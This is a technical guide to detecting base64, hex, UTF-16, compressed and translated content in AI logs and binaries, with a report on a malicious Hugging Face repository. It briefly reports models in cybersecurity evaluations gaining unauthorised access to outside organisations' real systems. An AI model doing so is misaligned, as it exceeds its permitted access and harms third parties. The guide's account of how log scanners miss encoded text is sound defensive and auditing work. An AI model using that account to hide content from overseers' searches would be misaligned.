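# Finding encoded and translated content in searches of AI model logs and binaries

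## What a keyword search of model logs and binaries looks for

Keyword search is the simplest way to find something in a large amount of data. An investigator supplies a word or phrase, and a program such as grep, the standard Unix search tool, reports every place where that exact sequence of characters occurs. People who audit AI systems run these searches over model logs, which are records an AI system produces as it runs, and over binaries, which are files that hold data for machines to process. The method is fast and takes little computing power, and a second person can repeat the search and get the same result. But the program compares stored bytes, and the same content can be stored as many different sequences of bytes.

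An auditor who suspects that a password leaked during an AI agent's session might search the records for the word "password" and find nothing. The word may be absent, or it may be in the records as base64 (an encoding that rewrites data in an alphabet of 64 characters), inside a ZIP file, or in Spanish. The auditor needs further evidence before concluding that the word is absent.

### Bytes and character tables

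A file is a sequence of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. The same byte can stand for a letter or part of a picture, depending on how a program reads the file. To read text, a program uses a character table, which pairs characters with numbers. ASCII, an early table that many later ones extend, covers the English letters, digits and common punctuation with the numbers 0 to 127. Programmers usually write bytes in hex, with two characters per byte, so "password" in ASCII is 70 61 73 73 77 6f 72 64.

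A different table gives different bytes for the same letters. The *Forensic String Searching Tool Requirements Specification* (2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the letter Z as 01011010 in ASCII and 11101001 in EBCDIC, a table that some IBM systems used. Unicode, the modern standard, assigns one number to each character in most of the world's writing systems but allows several ways to write that number as bytes. UTF-8 uses one to four bytes per character and keeps the ASCII values, so plain ASCII text is already valid UTF-8, as Yergeau explains in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (2003). UTF-16 uses two or four bytes per character and puts a zero byte beside the ASCII value of an English letter, so "password" begins 70 00 61 00 73 00, or 00 70 00 61 00 73 where the software puts the high byte first. According to the Unicode Consortium's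 *UTF-8, UTF-16, UTF-32 & BOM*, UTF-8 is the most common form on the web, while Java and Windows use UTF-16. A search for the eight ASCII bytes of "password" can therefore miss the word in the memory of a Windows machine.

Encodings differ more for text in languages other than English. The Japanese word for the Japanese language has three characters, which take nine bytes in UTF-8 (E6 97 A5 E6 9C AC E8 AA 9E, in Yergeau's example) and six in UTF-16. The same visible text can also have different bytes within one encoding. An e with an acute accent can be stored as a single character or as a plain e followed by a separate accent character. The two look the same on screen, but a search for one misses the other unless the software first converts both to a common form.

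Specialists call these tables, which turn letters into bytes, "character encodings". The name can cause confusion with encodings such as base64, a further step that rewrites existing bytes as other characters.

### How the matching works

A basic keyword search looks for the keyword's exact bytes, consecutively and in order, so one different byte prevents a match. "Password" begins with a different byte from "password" (50 instead of 70 in hexadecimal), so the user has to tell the program to ignore case to find both. A regular expression is a little more flexible because it describes a pattern that many strings can match. NIST gives the example of searching for US social security numbers with a pattern of nine digits in a row. This pattern also matches many other nine-digit numbers, and it misses social security numbers written out in words.

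The NIST specification treats a query as a set of settings, including the keyword and the character representation, which is how the program should interpret the bits it reads. It requires a tool to return exactly the strings that the query specifies. A tool can therefore meet the requirement and still miss a password stored on a disk in base64 if the query didn't specify the base64 form.

Search tools can also miss text that users ask them to find. NIST's *String Search Tool Testing* (2018), a talk on informal trials of widely used forensic tools, describes one tool that missed the UTF-16 copies of its test words, while another ran the same tests without trouble. Default settings can hide results too. Zero bytes lead grep to classify a file as binary, and GNU's *File and Directory Selection*, part of the grep manual, explains that grep then suppresses the matching lines and reports only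 that a binary file matches. Another setting makes grep assume that such files contain no match. English text in UTF-16 is half zero bytes, so grep can treat a readable document as binary.

### Model logs and binaries

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, define a log as any record that comes from using an AI system. Many of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Their definition takes in a good deal more than conversation:

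- model inputs, such as user messages, prompts and instructions;
- model outputs, including replies, chain-of-thought reasoning and tool calls, which are requests to run an outside program such as a web browser;
- the environment's side of the exchange, such as tool outputs, responses from other software and terminal commands;
- metadata, such as timestamps, token counts and error codes.

A transcript is the part of a log that records one conversation or agent run in order. A scanner is any automated check run over logs. The most basic kind is string matching, which suits fixed wording such as "command not found" because a computer prints it the same way every time.

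Which parts of a log are searched can matter as much as which keywords are used. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, in which error messages showed the models a file path containing "/benchmark/" and so revealed that they were being evaluated. Researchers discovered this only later. A search of only the models' own messages could easily have missed the path, since it was in the error messages.

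"Binaries" is a looser word. It covers model weight files, which store the numbers a model learned in training, often with a little text such as settings or a vocabulary list. Packaged AI applications, which bundle program code with prompts, images and configuration, are also binaries. So are disk images, which are byte-for-byte copies of a drive, and memory captures, which copy a running computer's working memory. Investigators call a raw copy of such bytes a binary dump.

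A keyword search of a weight file covers only the text stored alongside the model's numbers, so it can't show what the model can recite. Training spreads what the model learns across those numbers, and the model may be able to recite a sentence from its training data even if no file contains that sentence as a string. Disk images contain more than intact files. For example, DFTT, a collection of test images for forensic tools, includes a string that starts at the end of one file and continues into slack space, the unused remainder of the disk block where the file ends. Only some tools find this string, but DFTT does not count a miss as an error if the tool's documentation makes its behaviour clear.

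These searches usually have narrow purposes. A security team looks for a leaked key, the secret string that gives a program access to an online service. The makers of a benchmark put a canary string, a unique label, in their files so that anyone who later finds it in training data or a model's output has evidence that the benchmark leaked. Evaluators look for signs that an agent reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs for such signs in July 2026 and identified three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations.

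### Five ways the same content stops matching

The payload is the content an investigator wants to find, whatever form it takes. Its bytes can change so that they no longer match the keyword, even though its substance stays the same. Five kinds of change do this, and a machine can reverse only some of them.

| Change | "password" afterwards | Can software undo it? | What that requires |
|---|---|---|---|
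| Encoding | cGFzc3dvcmQ= in base64; 70617373776f7264 in hex | Yes, exactly | Recognising the rule |
| Compression | 2B 48 2C 2E 2E CF 2F 4A 01 00 (bytes from the common "deflate" method, for the word alone) | Yes, exactly | Knowing the format and, as a rule, having the start of the compressed data |
| Encryption | Bytes that depend on the key | Only with the key | The key and the method |
| Translation | contraseña, Passwort, パスワード | Approximately | Identifying the language, then a dictionary or translation system |
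| Paraphrase | "the phrase she types to log in" | No | A judgement about meaning, by a person or a language model |

An encoding is a fixed, reversible rule for writing the same data in other characters. It uses no key, so anyone who recognises the rule can reverse it. *bulk_extractor 1.5 overview*, Garfinkel's presentation of his own disk-forensics program, lists base64 under "encoded" and two other schemes under "obfuscated": ROT13, which shifts each letter thirteen places, and an operation that flips every bit. The label "obfuscated" reflects why people usually use these two schemes, but both are still encodings because neither involves a secret.

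Most encoding in logs is innocent. E-mail programs write attachments in base64 because the mail system was designed for plain text, and software that sends an image to a model often does the same. Many programs that write JSON, a text format common in logs, replace letters outside ASCII with numeric escapes by default. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of the Polish word "wyjście", which becomes "wyj\u015Bcie". In the same way, "contraseña" becomes "contrase\u00f1a", so a search for the Spanish word as it is normally spelled finds no match. Encoded text is therefore worth decoding, though its presence alone is little reason for suspicion.

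Compression, which is just as ordinary, shortens data by removing repetition. The compressed form of a keyword depends on the text around it, so the software can't search for a ready-made list of compressed forms and has to decompress the data first. Garfinkel typed one sentence containing an e-mail address into Microsoft Word and saved it in three formats. A search of the raw bytes finds the address only in the older .doc file, where it is visible twice. The .docx file is a ZIP archive, which holds several compressed files, and the PDF stores its text in compressed streams.

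Formatting can also make a word harder to find. In trials that NIST described in 2018, a .docx file contained the word "nitroglycerin" with bold and underline tags in the middle. One tool found the word with an indexed search, which uses a word list prepared in advance, but missed it with a live search. The speaker suspected that his own configuration had caused the miss, so a missed word may be the result of user error.

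Unlike encoding, encryption needs a key. Software can restore the original exactly if the investigator has the key and knows the method. Without the key, well-encrypted data shows no usable trace of the word, and the investigator can record only that there is a region nobody could read. Investigators can sometimes find the key, because programs hold keys in memory while they work. Garfinkel's program writes possible keys for AES, a widely used encryption method, to one of its output files.

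Encoding, compression and encryption rewrite bytes without losing information, but translation and paraphrase change the words themselves, so no procedure is guaranteed to recover the original wording. The Spanish "clave", for example, may mean a password, a code or a key, and a translation system has to pick one from the context. Paraphrase is harder to reverse because no dictionary links the new wording to the old. Dubois and colleagues ran into this problem in plain English, when a short list of refusal words missed transcripts in which models had clearly refused.

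The five changes can also occur together. A log may hold a base64 attachment that decodes to a compressed file, which contains a Spanish sentence with its accented letters escaped. An investigator has to undo these layers in order, starting with the outermost.

### Misses and false alarms

A search can miss a string that is present or flag one that doesn't matter. The software itself errs mostly by missing strings, as one would expect of a program that only compares bytes. In NIST's 2018 trials, most of the odd behaviour could cause a tool to overlook a string, and the speaker saw no case in which a tool reported a string that was absent.

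False alarms come from bytes that match the search term but aren't evidence of what the searcher is looking for. Garfinkel shows a list of apparent credit card numbers that, in context, are photo identifiers in web addresses. A search for "password" produces even more false alarms, because the word appears on login screens and in most software manuals. Some older character tables also cause accidental matches. In Shift-JIS, a Japanese table, the byte for "a" can also be the second byte of a Japanese character, so a search for "a" may match part of that character. The Unicode Consortium notes that UTF-16 is designed to avoid this problem.

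In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its July search for transcripts with internet access had missed a set of them. It had used an AI agent for the search because there was a lot of material and little time. Anthropic found the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. They contained an incident from January 2026, which raised the number of known incidents from three to four.

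The company then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage scanned for signs such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet), and it flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about one in fifty. Claude reviewed those in a second stage and found the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, and no other case as severe. A task description or a manual can easily contain a web address, so a broad pattern misses fewer incidents but flags many more transcripts to read. The extra reading is often worthwhile, because a person can dismiss a false alarm after reading the lines around it but won't know to check a transcript that the search missed.

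Investigators can make an empty result more informative in several ways. The simplest is to search for the keyword's base64 and hex forms as well. Structural parsing uses the rules of a file's format to recover each field before the search. If the format is unknown or damaged, investigators can try to decode every region that might be encoded and search the output. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the possible characters or bytes occur, can help them locate regions that no decoder recognised. To find translated content, they can use keyword lists in several languages or software that compares meanings. They can then roughly estimate how much these methods still miss with a seeded test, in which they plant known payloads in a copy of the data and count how many the search finds.

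## Why a phrase disappears in base64 and hex, and how to search for its encoded form

Base64 and hex follow fixed public rules, so an investigator can work out what a word looks like after encoding and search for that. *Base-N Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) is the standard that programmers still use for these rules. Hex is easier to search because each byte becomes the same two characters wherever it appears. Base64 mixes the bits of neighbouring bytes, so a word has three possible encodings, depending on its position in the text. Searching for only one of them will miss the word about two times in three.

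### How base64 rewrites "password"

A byte has eight bits, or binary digits. A base64 character carries only six, because its alphabet has 64 characters: the capital letters, the small letters, the ten digits, "+" and "/". The smallest number that both eight and six divide is 24, so base64 takes three bytes at a time and writes them as four characters. The first three letters of "password" work out like this:

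| Step | Result for "pas" |
|---|---|
| Three bytes | 01110000 01100001 01110011 |
| The same 24 bits in sixes | 011100 000110 000101 110011 |
| As numbers | 28, 6, 5, 51 |
| Characters at those places in the alphabet | c, G, F, z |

The next three letters, "swo", become c3dv in the same way. That leaves "rd", which has 16 bits. The encoder adds two zero bits to reach 18, writes cmQ, and fills the last place in the group with an equals sign. The whole word becomes cGFzc3dvcmQ=.

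A search for cGFzc3dvcmQ=, the base64 form of "password", finds the word only when it starts a new group of three bytes and nothing comes after it. People usually make the search string with the Unix command "echo", which adds an invisible newline to its output. Encoding that output gives cGFzc3dvcmQK, which matches only if a newline follows the word. 020d (2024), in *Detecting encoded base64 content*, describes this mistake in rules meant to catch the word "powershell" and points out that a team that never tests its rules may not notice it.

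### Three forms of one word

Putting one space in front of "password" shifts every bit eight places to the right, so the six-bit groups split the letters at different points. The encoding changes from cGFzc3dvcmQ= to IHBhc3N3b3Jk, and the two have almost nothing in common. A second space gives a third version, ICBwYXNzd29yZA==. With a third space, the word is back at the start of a group, and the output is four characters for the spaces followed by cGFzc3dvcmQ=. *Base64 Tricks* (remy, 2023) shows the same cycle by sliding a block of six Zs through a row of As, one place at a time.

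Only the phrase's byte offset matters, that is, whether it starts 0, 1 or 2 bytes into a group of three. *Searching for Content in Base-64 Strings* (Holmes, 2017) gives the standard method, which is to encode the phrase at all three offsets and discard the characters that depend on neighbouring bytes.

When "password" is encoded at offset 0, the final Q holds the last four bits of "d" and two bits of the next byte, so in a longer text that character could be Q, R, S or T. At offset 1, the first character comes entirely from the byte before the word, and the second takes two of its bits from that byte. At offset 2, the preceding bytes affect the first three characters, and the byte after the word affects the last one.

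| Byte offset | Encoded example | Characters to drop | String to search for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cGFzc3dvcmQ= | Q= at the end | cGFzc3dvcm |
| 1 | IHBhc3N3b3Jk | IH at the start | Bhc3N3b3Jk |
| 2 | ICBwYXNzd29yZA== | ICB at the start, A== at the end | wYXNzd29yZ |

Any unbroken base64 text in the standard alphabet that contains "password", in small ASCII letters, must contain one of these three strings.

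A search that leaves out an offset can find nothing even when the phrase is there. The documentation for *base64-search*, a JavaScript library on npm, has an example record in which one field is an encoded sentence that mentions datarequests.org twice. The name by itself encodes as ZGF0YXJlcXVlc3RzLm9yZw==, but that string doesn't appear in the record. The first mention starts one byte into a group, so its encoding looks completely different. The second starts at the beginning of a group and matches for 21 characters, but the slash after the name changes the next character from w to y.

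Trimming makes the search slightly less exact. Each of the three strings for "password" fixes 60 of the word's 64 bits, so it also matches 15 other eight-byte sequences. The string for offset 2, for instance, also matches "passwore". At offset 1 this is useful, because "P" and "p" end in the same four bits, so the search also finds "Password". The manual for YARA, a program that searches files and memory for patterns, notes that a search for "This program cannot" can match "Dhis program cannow".

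One remedy is to check each match by decoding it. 020d's rules for Suricata, a program that monitors network traffic, search for a trimmed string and step back to the start of its group. They then decode from there and check that the full word "powershell" appears. Another remedy is to keep the partly determined characters and list their possible values. At offset 0, the pattern is cGFzc3dvcm followed by Q, R, S or T, which fully determines the "d".

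### Hex and two-byte text

In hex, "password" is 70617373776f7264 at every position, and an investigator has no characters to trim. The variation is in how programs lay the digits out:

- with capitals, 70617373776F7264;
- with spaces, 70 61 73 73 77 6f 72 64;
- with a prefix on each byte, \x70\x61\x73\x73\x77\x6f\x72\x64, as in much program code.

One regular expression can cover all of these if it ignores the case of the hex digits and allows an optional separator or prefix between bytes. Capitals in the original word are also simple to handle because a capital letter changes only the first digit of its pair, from 7 to 5 or from 6 to 4.

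Hex dumps, which programs print so that people can inspect raw bytes, are harder to search. The common tool xxd prints 16 bytes per line with an address at the start of each line, so an eight-byte word is split across two lines in 7 of its 16 possible starting positions. On most computers, hexdump also swaps the two bytes in each pair by default, so "password" appears as 6170 7373 6f77 6472. Converting the dump back to bytes before searching avoids both problems.

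A search through a long run of hex digits can also return a false match that starts in the middle of a byte. If the run has a clear beginning, the investigator can rule out such matches by counting the digits before them. Each byte is two digits, so a real match has an even number of digits before it.

Text in UTF-16, which Windows uses, needs its own search patterns in both base64 and hex. Each English letter is followed by a zero byte, so "password" becomes cABhAHMAcwB3AG8AcgBkAA== in base64. The many capital As make this form easier to spot, since A stands for six zero bits. The UTF-16 version also has three possible offsets, which give the trimmed strings cABhAHMAcwB3AG8AcgBkA, AAYQBzAHMAdwBvAHIAZA and wAGEAcwBzAHcAbwByAGQA.

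Anyone searching the records of an AI agent that works on Windows is likely to need patterns for base64-encoded UTF-16 text, because PowerShell, the Windows command language, has an option called EncodedCommand that accepts a whole command in that form. Holmes shows such commands in Windows event logs. A pattern for "My voice is my" returned all four test entries, and a pattern for "My voice is my passport" returned the one entry with the full phrase.

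### Software that builds the patterns

YARA has generated these strings automatically since version 4.0.0 (Stevens, 2020, *YARA's BASE64 Strings*). The user writes the phrase in a rule and adds the word "base64", and YARA searches for all three trimmed forms.

A second keyword, "base64wide", finds base64 text that a program has stored with two bytes per character. It is easy to confuse with "wide", which applies to the original phrase before encoding. A base64 string in the memory of a Windows program might need either or both. For people who don't know which they need, Stevens gives a rule with "ascii wide base64 base64wide" after the phrase. This produces twelve patterns, three offsets for each of the four combinations.

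The twelve do not include the phrase in plain text, so YARA users have to add a second string for that. The "wide" keyword only puts a zero byte after each byte of the phrase. VirusTotal's *Text patterns*, the manual for the newer version YARA-X, warns that this does not give true UTF-16 for non-English characters. For a word such as "contraseña", the user can write the correct bytes with \x codes.

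CyberChef, a free toolbox for converting data, has a "Show Base64 offsets" operation that displays the three base64 forms of a phrase and marks the characters that are safe to search for. It is useful for a single search or for checking someone else's pattern. It runs in the user's browser and, according to *CyberChef*, doesn't send the input anywhere, which matters when the phrase is a leaked key.

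Sigma is more convenient for logs that are already in a search system. It is a common format for search rules, which software translates into queries for particular products. Its "base64offset" modifier turns the term /bin/bash into three queries, for L2Jpbi9iYXNo, 9iaW4vYmFza and vYmluL2Jhc2, with wildcards on both sides. The wildcards are necessary because a search index that stores whole words can treat an encoded attachment as one very long word, and a query for ten characters from its middle would otherwise find nothing. Josefsson notes in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (2025), an expired draft revision of the standard, that older search tools also split text at "+" and "/". These tools may therefore cut an encoded block at arbitrary points.

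Regular expressions can also match variations of the phrase. InQuest's *Base64 Encoded Regular Expressions for Fun and Profit* describes a generator that takes an ordinary regular expression and returns one that matches the same text after base64 encoding. Where the phrase only partly determines a base64 character, the new expression lists the possible characters, which is more precise than trimming them.

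The generated expressions can get unwieldy. InQuest asked for "Start-Process" in any mix of capitals, then one or more spaces or tabs, then "calc.exe" in single or double quotation marks. The generator returned an expression thousands of characters long. Most of that length comes from the spaces, because each extra one moves everything after it to a different offset, so the expression has to include several versions of the rest of the command.

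### Capital letters

The setting that makes an ordinary search ignore case doesn't work properly on base64, because c and C represent different values. "password" encodes as cGFzc3dvcmQ= and "PASSWORD" as UEFTU1dPUkQ=, which differ in more than capitalization. In YARA, combining the case-ignoring keyword, "nocase", with "base64" causes an error. The simple solution is to list the likely spellings, such as "password", "Password" and "PASSWORD", and let the program encode each one.

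That won't catch "pAssWord", and an eight-letter word can be capitalized in 256 ways. 020d's method covers them all. In ASCII, a capital letter differs from its lowercase form by exactly one bit, and each base64 character contains at most one of these bits, so each position in the encoded word has at most two possible characters. In 020d's example, one regular expression matched all 1,024 variants of "powershell".

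The two possible characters are simply the ones in the small-letter form and the all-capitals form:

| Byte offset | From "password" | From "PASSWORD" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cGFzc3dvcm | UEFTU1dPUk |
| 1 | Bhc3N3b3Jk | BBU1NXT1JE |
| 2 | wYXNzd29yZ | QQVNTV09SR |

A pattern that accepts either character at each position of a row matches every mix of upper and lower case at that offset. At offset 0, for example, the first character can be c or U, the second G or E, and the third only F. The pattern is looser than a fixed string, but it is still more than precise enough for an eight-letter word.

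Some log systems always ignore case, and Sigma does so by default. A base64 query that ignores case still finds the real matches, but it also returns more accidental ones because each letter in the pattern matches both its uppercase and lowercase forms.

### Line breaks

Many programs break base64 into lines. According to Josefsson's draft, the e-mail standard limits lines to 76 characters, and an older standard for encrypted mail uses 64. The Unix command *base64*, which encodes files, also breaks lines, by default at 76 characters according to Ubuntu's manual page. If an AI agent runs that command, the output in the model log will probably contain line breaks, and a search pattern won't match encoded text that is split across two lines.

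With 76-character lines, a line break splits the encoded form of "password" at about 12% of the places where the word can start. Each line holds 57 bytes, so there are 57 such places. At offset 0, the ten-character string starts at the 1st, 5th, 9th character and so on up to the 73rd. It must start by the 67th to fit on the line, so the last two positions fail. Two positions also fail at offset 1 and three at offset 2, making 7 out of 57. With 64-character lines, 7 out of 48 fail, or nearly 15%.

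Line breaks split longer phrases more often. "This program cannot" has patterns of 24 or 25 characters, and a line break splits it in 18 of its 57 placements, almost a third. An investigator who lengthens a phrase to reduce false alarms will therefore miss more occurrences in wrapped text.

The investigator can remove the line breaks before searching, or use a regular expression that allows one between any two characters. In JSON logs, a line break usually appears as a backslash followed by the letter n, which the investigator has to convert back to a real line break first.

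### Short keywords and chance matches

A short keyword leaves few characters after trimming. YARA-X's tests use "foob", for which the three strings are Zm9vY, Zvb2 and mb29i. A string as short as Zvb2 can easily appear by chance in a large encoded image.

If all 64 characters are equally likely, a four-character string has about a 1 in 16.8 million (64⁴) chance of matching at any given position. A billion base64 characters would then contain about 60 accidental matches for the four-character string and about one for each of the two five-character strings. About 750 one-megabyte screenshots take up a billion base64 characters, so a log of agents that use a computer screen could well contain that much.

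| Letters in the keyword | Fixed characters at offsets 0, 1 and 2 | Chance matches in a billion random characters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4, 3, 3 | about 7,700 |
| 4 | 5, 4, 5 | about 60 |
| 5 | 6, 6, 6 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 8, 7, 7 | 0.0005 |
| 8 | 10, 10, 10 | 0.000000003 |

Each additional fixed character divides the expected number of matches by 64, which is why it drops so much between four and five letters. In a system that ignores case, the estimate for "foob" rises from about 60 to about 500. These estimates suit images, compressed files and keys, whose base64 is close to random. Encoded prose is less random, so some fragments will be much more common in it.

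Decoding the matches removes nearly all the accidental ones for a four-letter word. A billion base64 characters decode to 750 million bytes, and there are about 4.3 billion possible four-byte sequences, so random data of that size would contain the word only about 0.2 times on average. VirusTotal says that YARA-X no longer reports the false matches that earlier versions did, but in exchange it doesn't accept phrases under three characters. For a three-letter keyword, searching for a longer phrase that contains it is usually better.

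### Other alphabets and repeated encoding

The characters "+" and "/" cause trouble in web addresses and file names, so a second version of base64 replaces them with "-" and "_". A search pattern needs a second form only if it contains "+" or "/". The three strings for "password" contain neither, so they work in both versions.

No English word needs the second form. The numbers for "+" and "/", 62 and 63, are 111110 and 111111 in binary. Every ASCII byte begins with a zero, so six bits can match either number only if they are the last six bits of a group's third byte. Among printable characters, only ">", "?" and "~" end in those bits. Web addresses often contain a question mark, so they may need the second form.

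Other languages are affected too, because their UTF-8 bytes often begin with ones. When the Japanese word パスワード ("password") starts one byte into a group, its encoding contains r+OD in standard base64 and r-OD in the web version. A search for the standard pattern would miss the web version.

Some programs use their own base64 alphabet, either for historical reasons or to avoid detection. The calculation is the same, but every character can change. In one YARA-X test, putting "." and "/" at the front of the alphabet turns "foobar" into Xk7tWkDw instead of Zm9vYmFy. The YARA programs accept any alphabet of 64 different characters, but the investigator has to know the alphabet, perhaps from the code that did the encoding.

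Sometimes a program encodes text that is already in base64, for example when it attaches a saved e-mail to another message. Each of the three strings can then fall at any of three offsets in the outer layer, which makes nine patterns, or 27 with a third layer. The first of the nine for "password" is Y0dGemMzZHZjb. Searching for UTF-16, several spellings or a second alphabet multiplies the number further. The outer layer also encodes any line breaks in the inner layer. Beyond one or two layers, decoding the data and searching the result is usually simpler.

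When there is only one layer of encoding, searching for the encoded form still has advantages over decoding. The searcher doesn't have to guess where the encoded block begins and ends, and remy points out that an automated system doesn't have to decode everything it processes.

### An encoded web address in a fake OpenAI repository

A search of this kind would have helped in a May 2026 case on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. In April, OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as a tool for finding and removing personal information in text. Someone then uploaded a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter, containing a harmful program and a nearly exact copy of OpenAI's description. It reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours.

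HiddenLayer, the security company that found it on 7 May, gives the details in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The company thinks the download count was almost certainly inflated. Hugging Face has since removed the repository.

The instructions told users to run loader.py or, on Windows, a batch file named start.bat. The loader printed fake training output, then switched off a security check on web connections. It decoded a base64 string to get a web address at jsonkeeper.com, a public site for storing JSON text. It fetched a document from that address and passed a command from the document to PowerShell in a hidden window. On Windows machines, this led to a program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

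A search of loader.py for "jsonkeeper" would have missed the address, and so would a search for anNvbmtlZXBlci5jb20=, the base64 form of "jsonkeeper.com" by itself. In the full address, the eight characters of "https://" come before the name, so the name starts at offset 2 within a three-byte base64 group. The string to search for at that offset is qc29ua2VlcGVyLmNvb.

An investigator who had never heard of jsonkeeper.com could still have found the address by searching for the three base64 strings for "https://", which are aHR0cHM6Ly, h0dHBzOi8v and odHRwczovL. The address was at the start of the encoded text, at offset 0, so the first string matches. Hive Security shows this in a simplified reconstruction of the loader, where the encoded text begins aHR0cHM6Ly9qc29ua2VlcGVy. A match is only a reason to decode the string and look at the address.

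HiddenLayer also found six other repositories, uploaded on 24 April under a different account, with a nearly identical loader that used the same address. HiddenLayer lists different file fingerprints for the two loaders, so a search for the first fingerprint would have missed the second loader. A search for the encoded address would find both if they store it in the same way. No search of these files could have found the PowerShell command, because the loader fetched it only when it ran. The attacker could also change the command at any time without changing the repository.

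## What happens to encoded strings in binary dumps

Investigators usually start on a binary dump by running strings, a Unix program that prints anything resembling text, and searching its output with grep. Garfinkel writes that on disk images this approach is slow, rereads the whole drive for every search, returns many false positives, and misses encoded data. How much it misses depends on the encoding. Strings prints Base64 intact, so a reader may spot it, but prints almost nothing from compressed text.

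### What strings prints

According to GNU's *strings(1)*, the manual for the version on most Linux systems, the program prints every run of at least four printable characters. Letters, digits, punctuation, spaces and tabs count as printable. A line break or any other control character ends the run, and by default so does any byte above 127. A few options matter for searches:

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
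| -n 12 | Prints only runs of 12 characters or more |
| -t x | Adds each run's position in the file, in hexadecimal |
| -a | Reads the whole file; some installations read only part of a program by default |
| -e l (small L) or -e b | Looks for UTF-16 text, with the low byte or the high byte first |
| -e S | Also accepts bytes above 127 as characters |

If a Windows program holds "password" in memory as UTF-16, `strings` won't print it by default, because the zero byte after each letter ends the run at one character. The `-e l` option prints the word but skips ordinary ASCII text, so searching a dump for both takes at least two passes.

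Accented letters split words in the output of GNU `strings`. In UTF-8, the "ñ" of "contraseña" takes two bytes above 127, so by default the program prints "contrase" and drops the final "a" as too short. The Russian word for password, "пароль", consists entirely of such bytes and disappears. The `-e S` option recovers both words in UTF-8 but also adds a lot of junk. For other encodings, Getreu's *Forensic Tool Development with Rust* presents Stringsext, a replacement that recognises Cyrillic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean text that GNU `strings` misses.

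### What each encoding leaves behind

| Form of "password" | Bytes in the dump | What strings prints by default |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | The ASCII text cGFzc3dvcmQ= | cGFzc3dvcmQ= |
| Hex | The ASCII text 70617373776f7264 | 70617373776f7264 |
| ROT13 | The ASCII text cnffjbeq | cnffjbeq |
| UTF-16 | 70 00 61 00 73 00 and so on | Nothing |
| Every bit flipped | 8F 9E 8C 8C 88 90 8D 9B | Nothing |
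| Deflate compression | 2B 48 2C 2E 2E CF 2F 4A 01 00 | +H,.. |

A grep for "password" fails on all six outputs. A person scrolling through the first two would probably still notice something, especially if the encoded text is long. Dave Hull, a forensic analyst writing for the training company SANS, had a case where a chat program kept images as base64 inside its log files. His tools identified files by their opening bytes, so they missed the images. Hull encoded many ordinary image files and found that in base64 GIFs begin with R0lG, JPEGs with /9j/ and PNGs with iVBO. Searching for those strings led him to more images, which affected the case. He needed only one form of each string because an encoded file starts at offset 0.

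Flipping every bit is one case of XOR masking, which combines each byte with a key byte and flips the bits where the key has a 1. A key of 255 turns every ASCII character into a value above 127, which `strings` doesn't print by default. A key of 2 turns "password" into "rcqqumpf", which `strings` does print, though few readers would notice it.

Compression is the hardest of these to notice. Garfinkel compresses three short lines, each with an e-mail address at company.com, from 48 bytes to 44. The longest printable run in the result is two characters, so `strings` prints nothing. But a .docx file still shows names such as word/document.xml, because ZIP leaves the names of its contents readable. Deflate can also store a block uncompressed, which leaves its text readable too.

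### Text that a program assembles as it runs

Some programs never store a word in one piece. Raabe (2019), in *FLARE Script Series*, describes "stackstrings", which malware builds by writing one character at a time to adjacent places on the stack, the running function's working memory. On an Intel processor, the instructions for the first two letters of "password" might be C6 45 F0 70 and C6 45 F1 61. The letters are four bytes apart with unprintable bytes between them, so the strings tool prints neither. The SANS Internet Storm Center shows a program that builds the folder name "Program Files" this way.

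The usual tool for such text is FLOSS, free software from the security company Mandiant. Mandiant's *FLARE Obfuscated String Solver* lists four kinds of string that it extracts:

- static strings, which are ordinary ASCII and UTF-16 text;
- stack strings;
- tight strings, which a program builds on the stack in scrambled form and then decodes in a short loop;
- decoded strings, which a separate function in the program unscrambles.

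For the last three, FLOSS emulates the code, which means it runs the program's instructions on a simulated processor without launching the program. *FLOSS Version 2.0* (Ballenthin, Raabe and Stancill, 2022) gives an example of a tight string. The malware puts the bytes 6D, 28, 46 and so on onto the stack, and a loop then changes them one by one. FLOSS builds the same bytes on a virtual stack, runs the loop, and reads off "InternetReadFile", the name of a Windows function for downloading data. It recovered 55 tight strings and 53 decoded strings from that file, where earlier versions had decoded none.

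The emulator has to look for text at the right moments. Raabe's related tool, ironstrings, checks the stack before each call to another function, since programs often build a string just before passing it on, and after any block of code with more than five writes to memory. Raabe wrote it because the analysis software that FLOSS relies on had failed to recognise most functions in a ransomware sample designed to resist analysis. Even the new tool couldn't process two of the functions. An empty FLOSS result may therefore mean that the emulation failed.

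FLOSS also needs an executable program to emulate. An investigator with a disk image has to extract the programs first.

Go and Rust programs record each string's length separately, so the strings need no zero byte at the end and sit directly next to each other. The `strings` tool prints them as one long run. A keyword search still works on that run, but it can match across a boundary. For example, "compass" followed by "wordlist" contains "password". Neighbouring text can also attach to a base64 string and shift the point where decoding has to start.

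A tool can separate the strings by using their recorded lengths. FLOSS handles Rust only in Windows programs for Intel-type processors, but *Decoding Rust strings* (Lodge, 2026) deals with a program from a device with an ARM processor. Lodge's short script looks for an address that points into the block of text, reads the next number as the length, and extracts the string.

### Memory captures

A memory capture can contain readable text that is encoded in the program file, because a program has to decode a string before using it. Ali, Case and Ahmed (2026) point out in *Memory Forensics Techniques for Automated Detection and Analysis of Go Malware* that strings a Go program creates while running stay in plain text in memory, even if a tool has scrambled the text in the file. They recovered the ransom note and the attackers' contact addresses from the memory of a machine infected with the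 Obscura ransomware.

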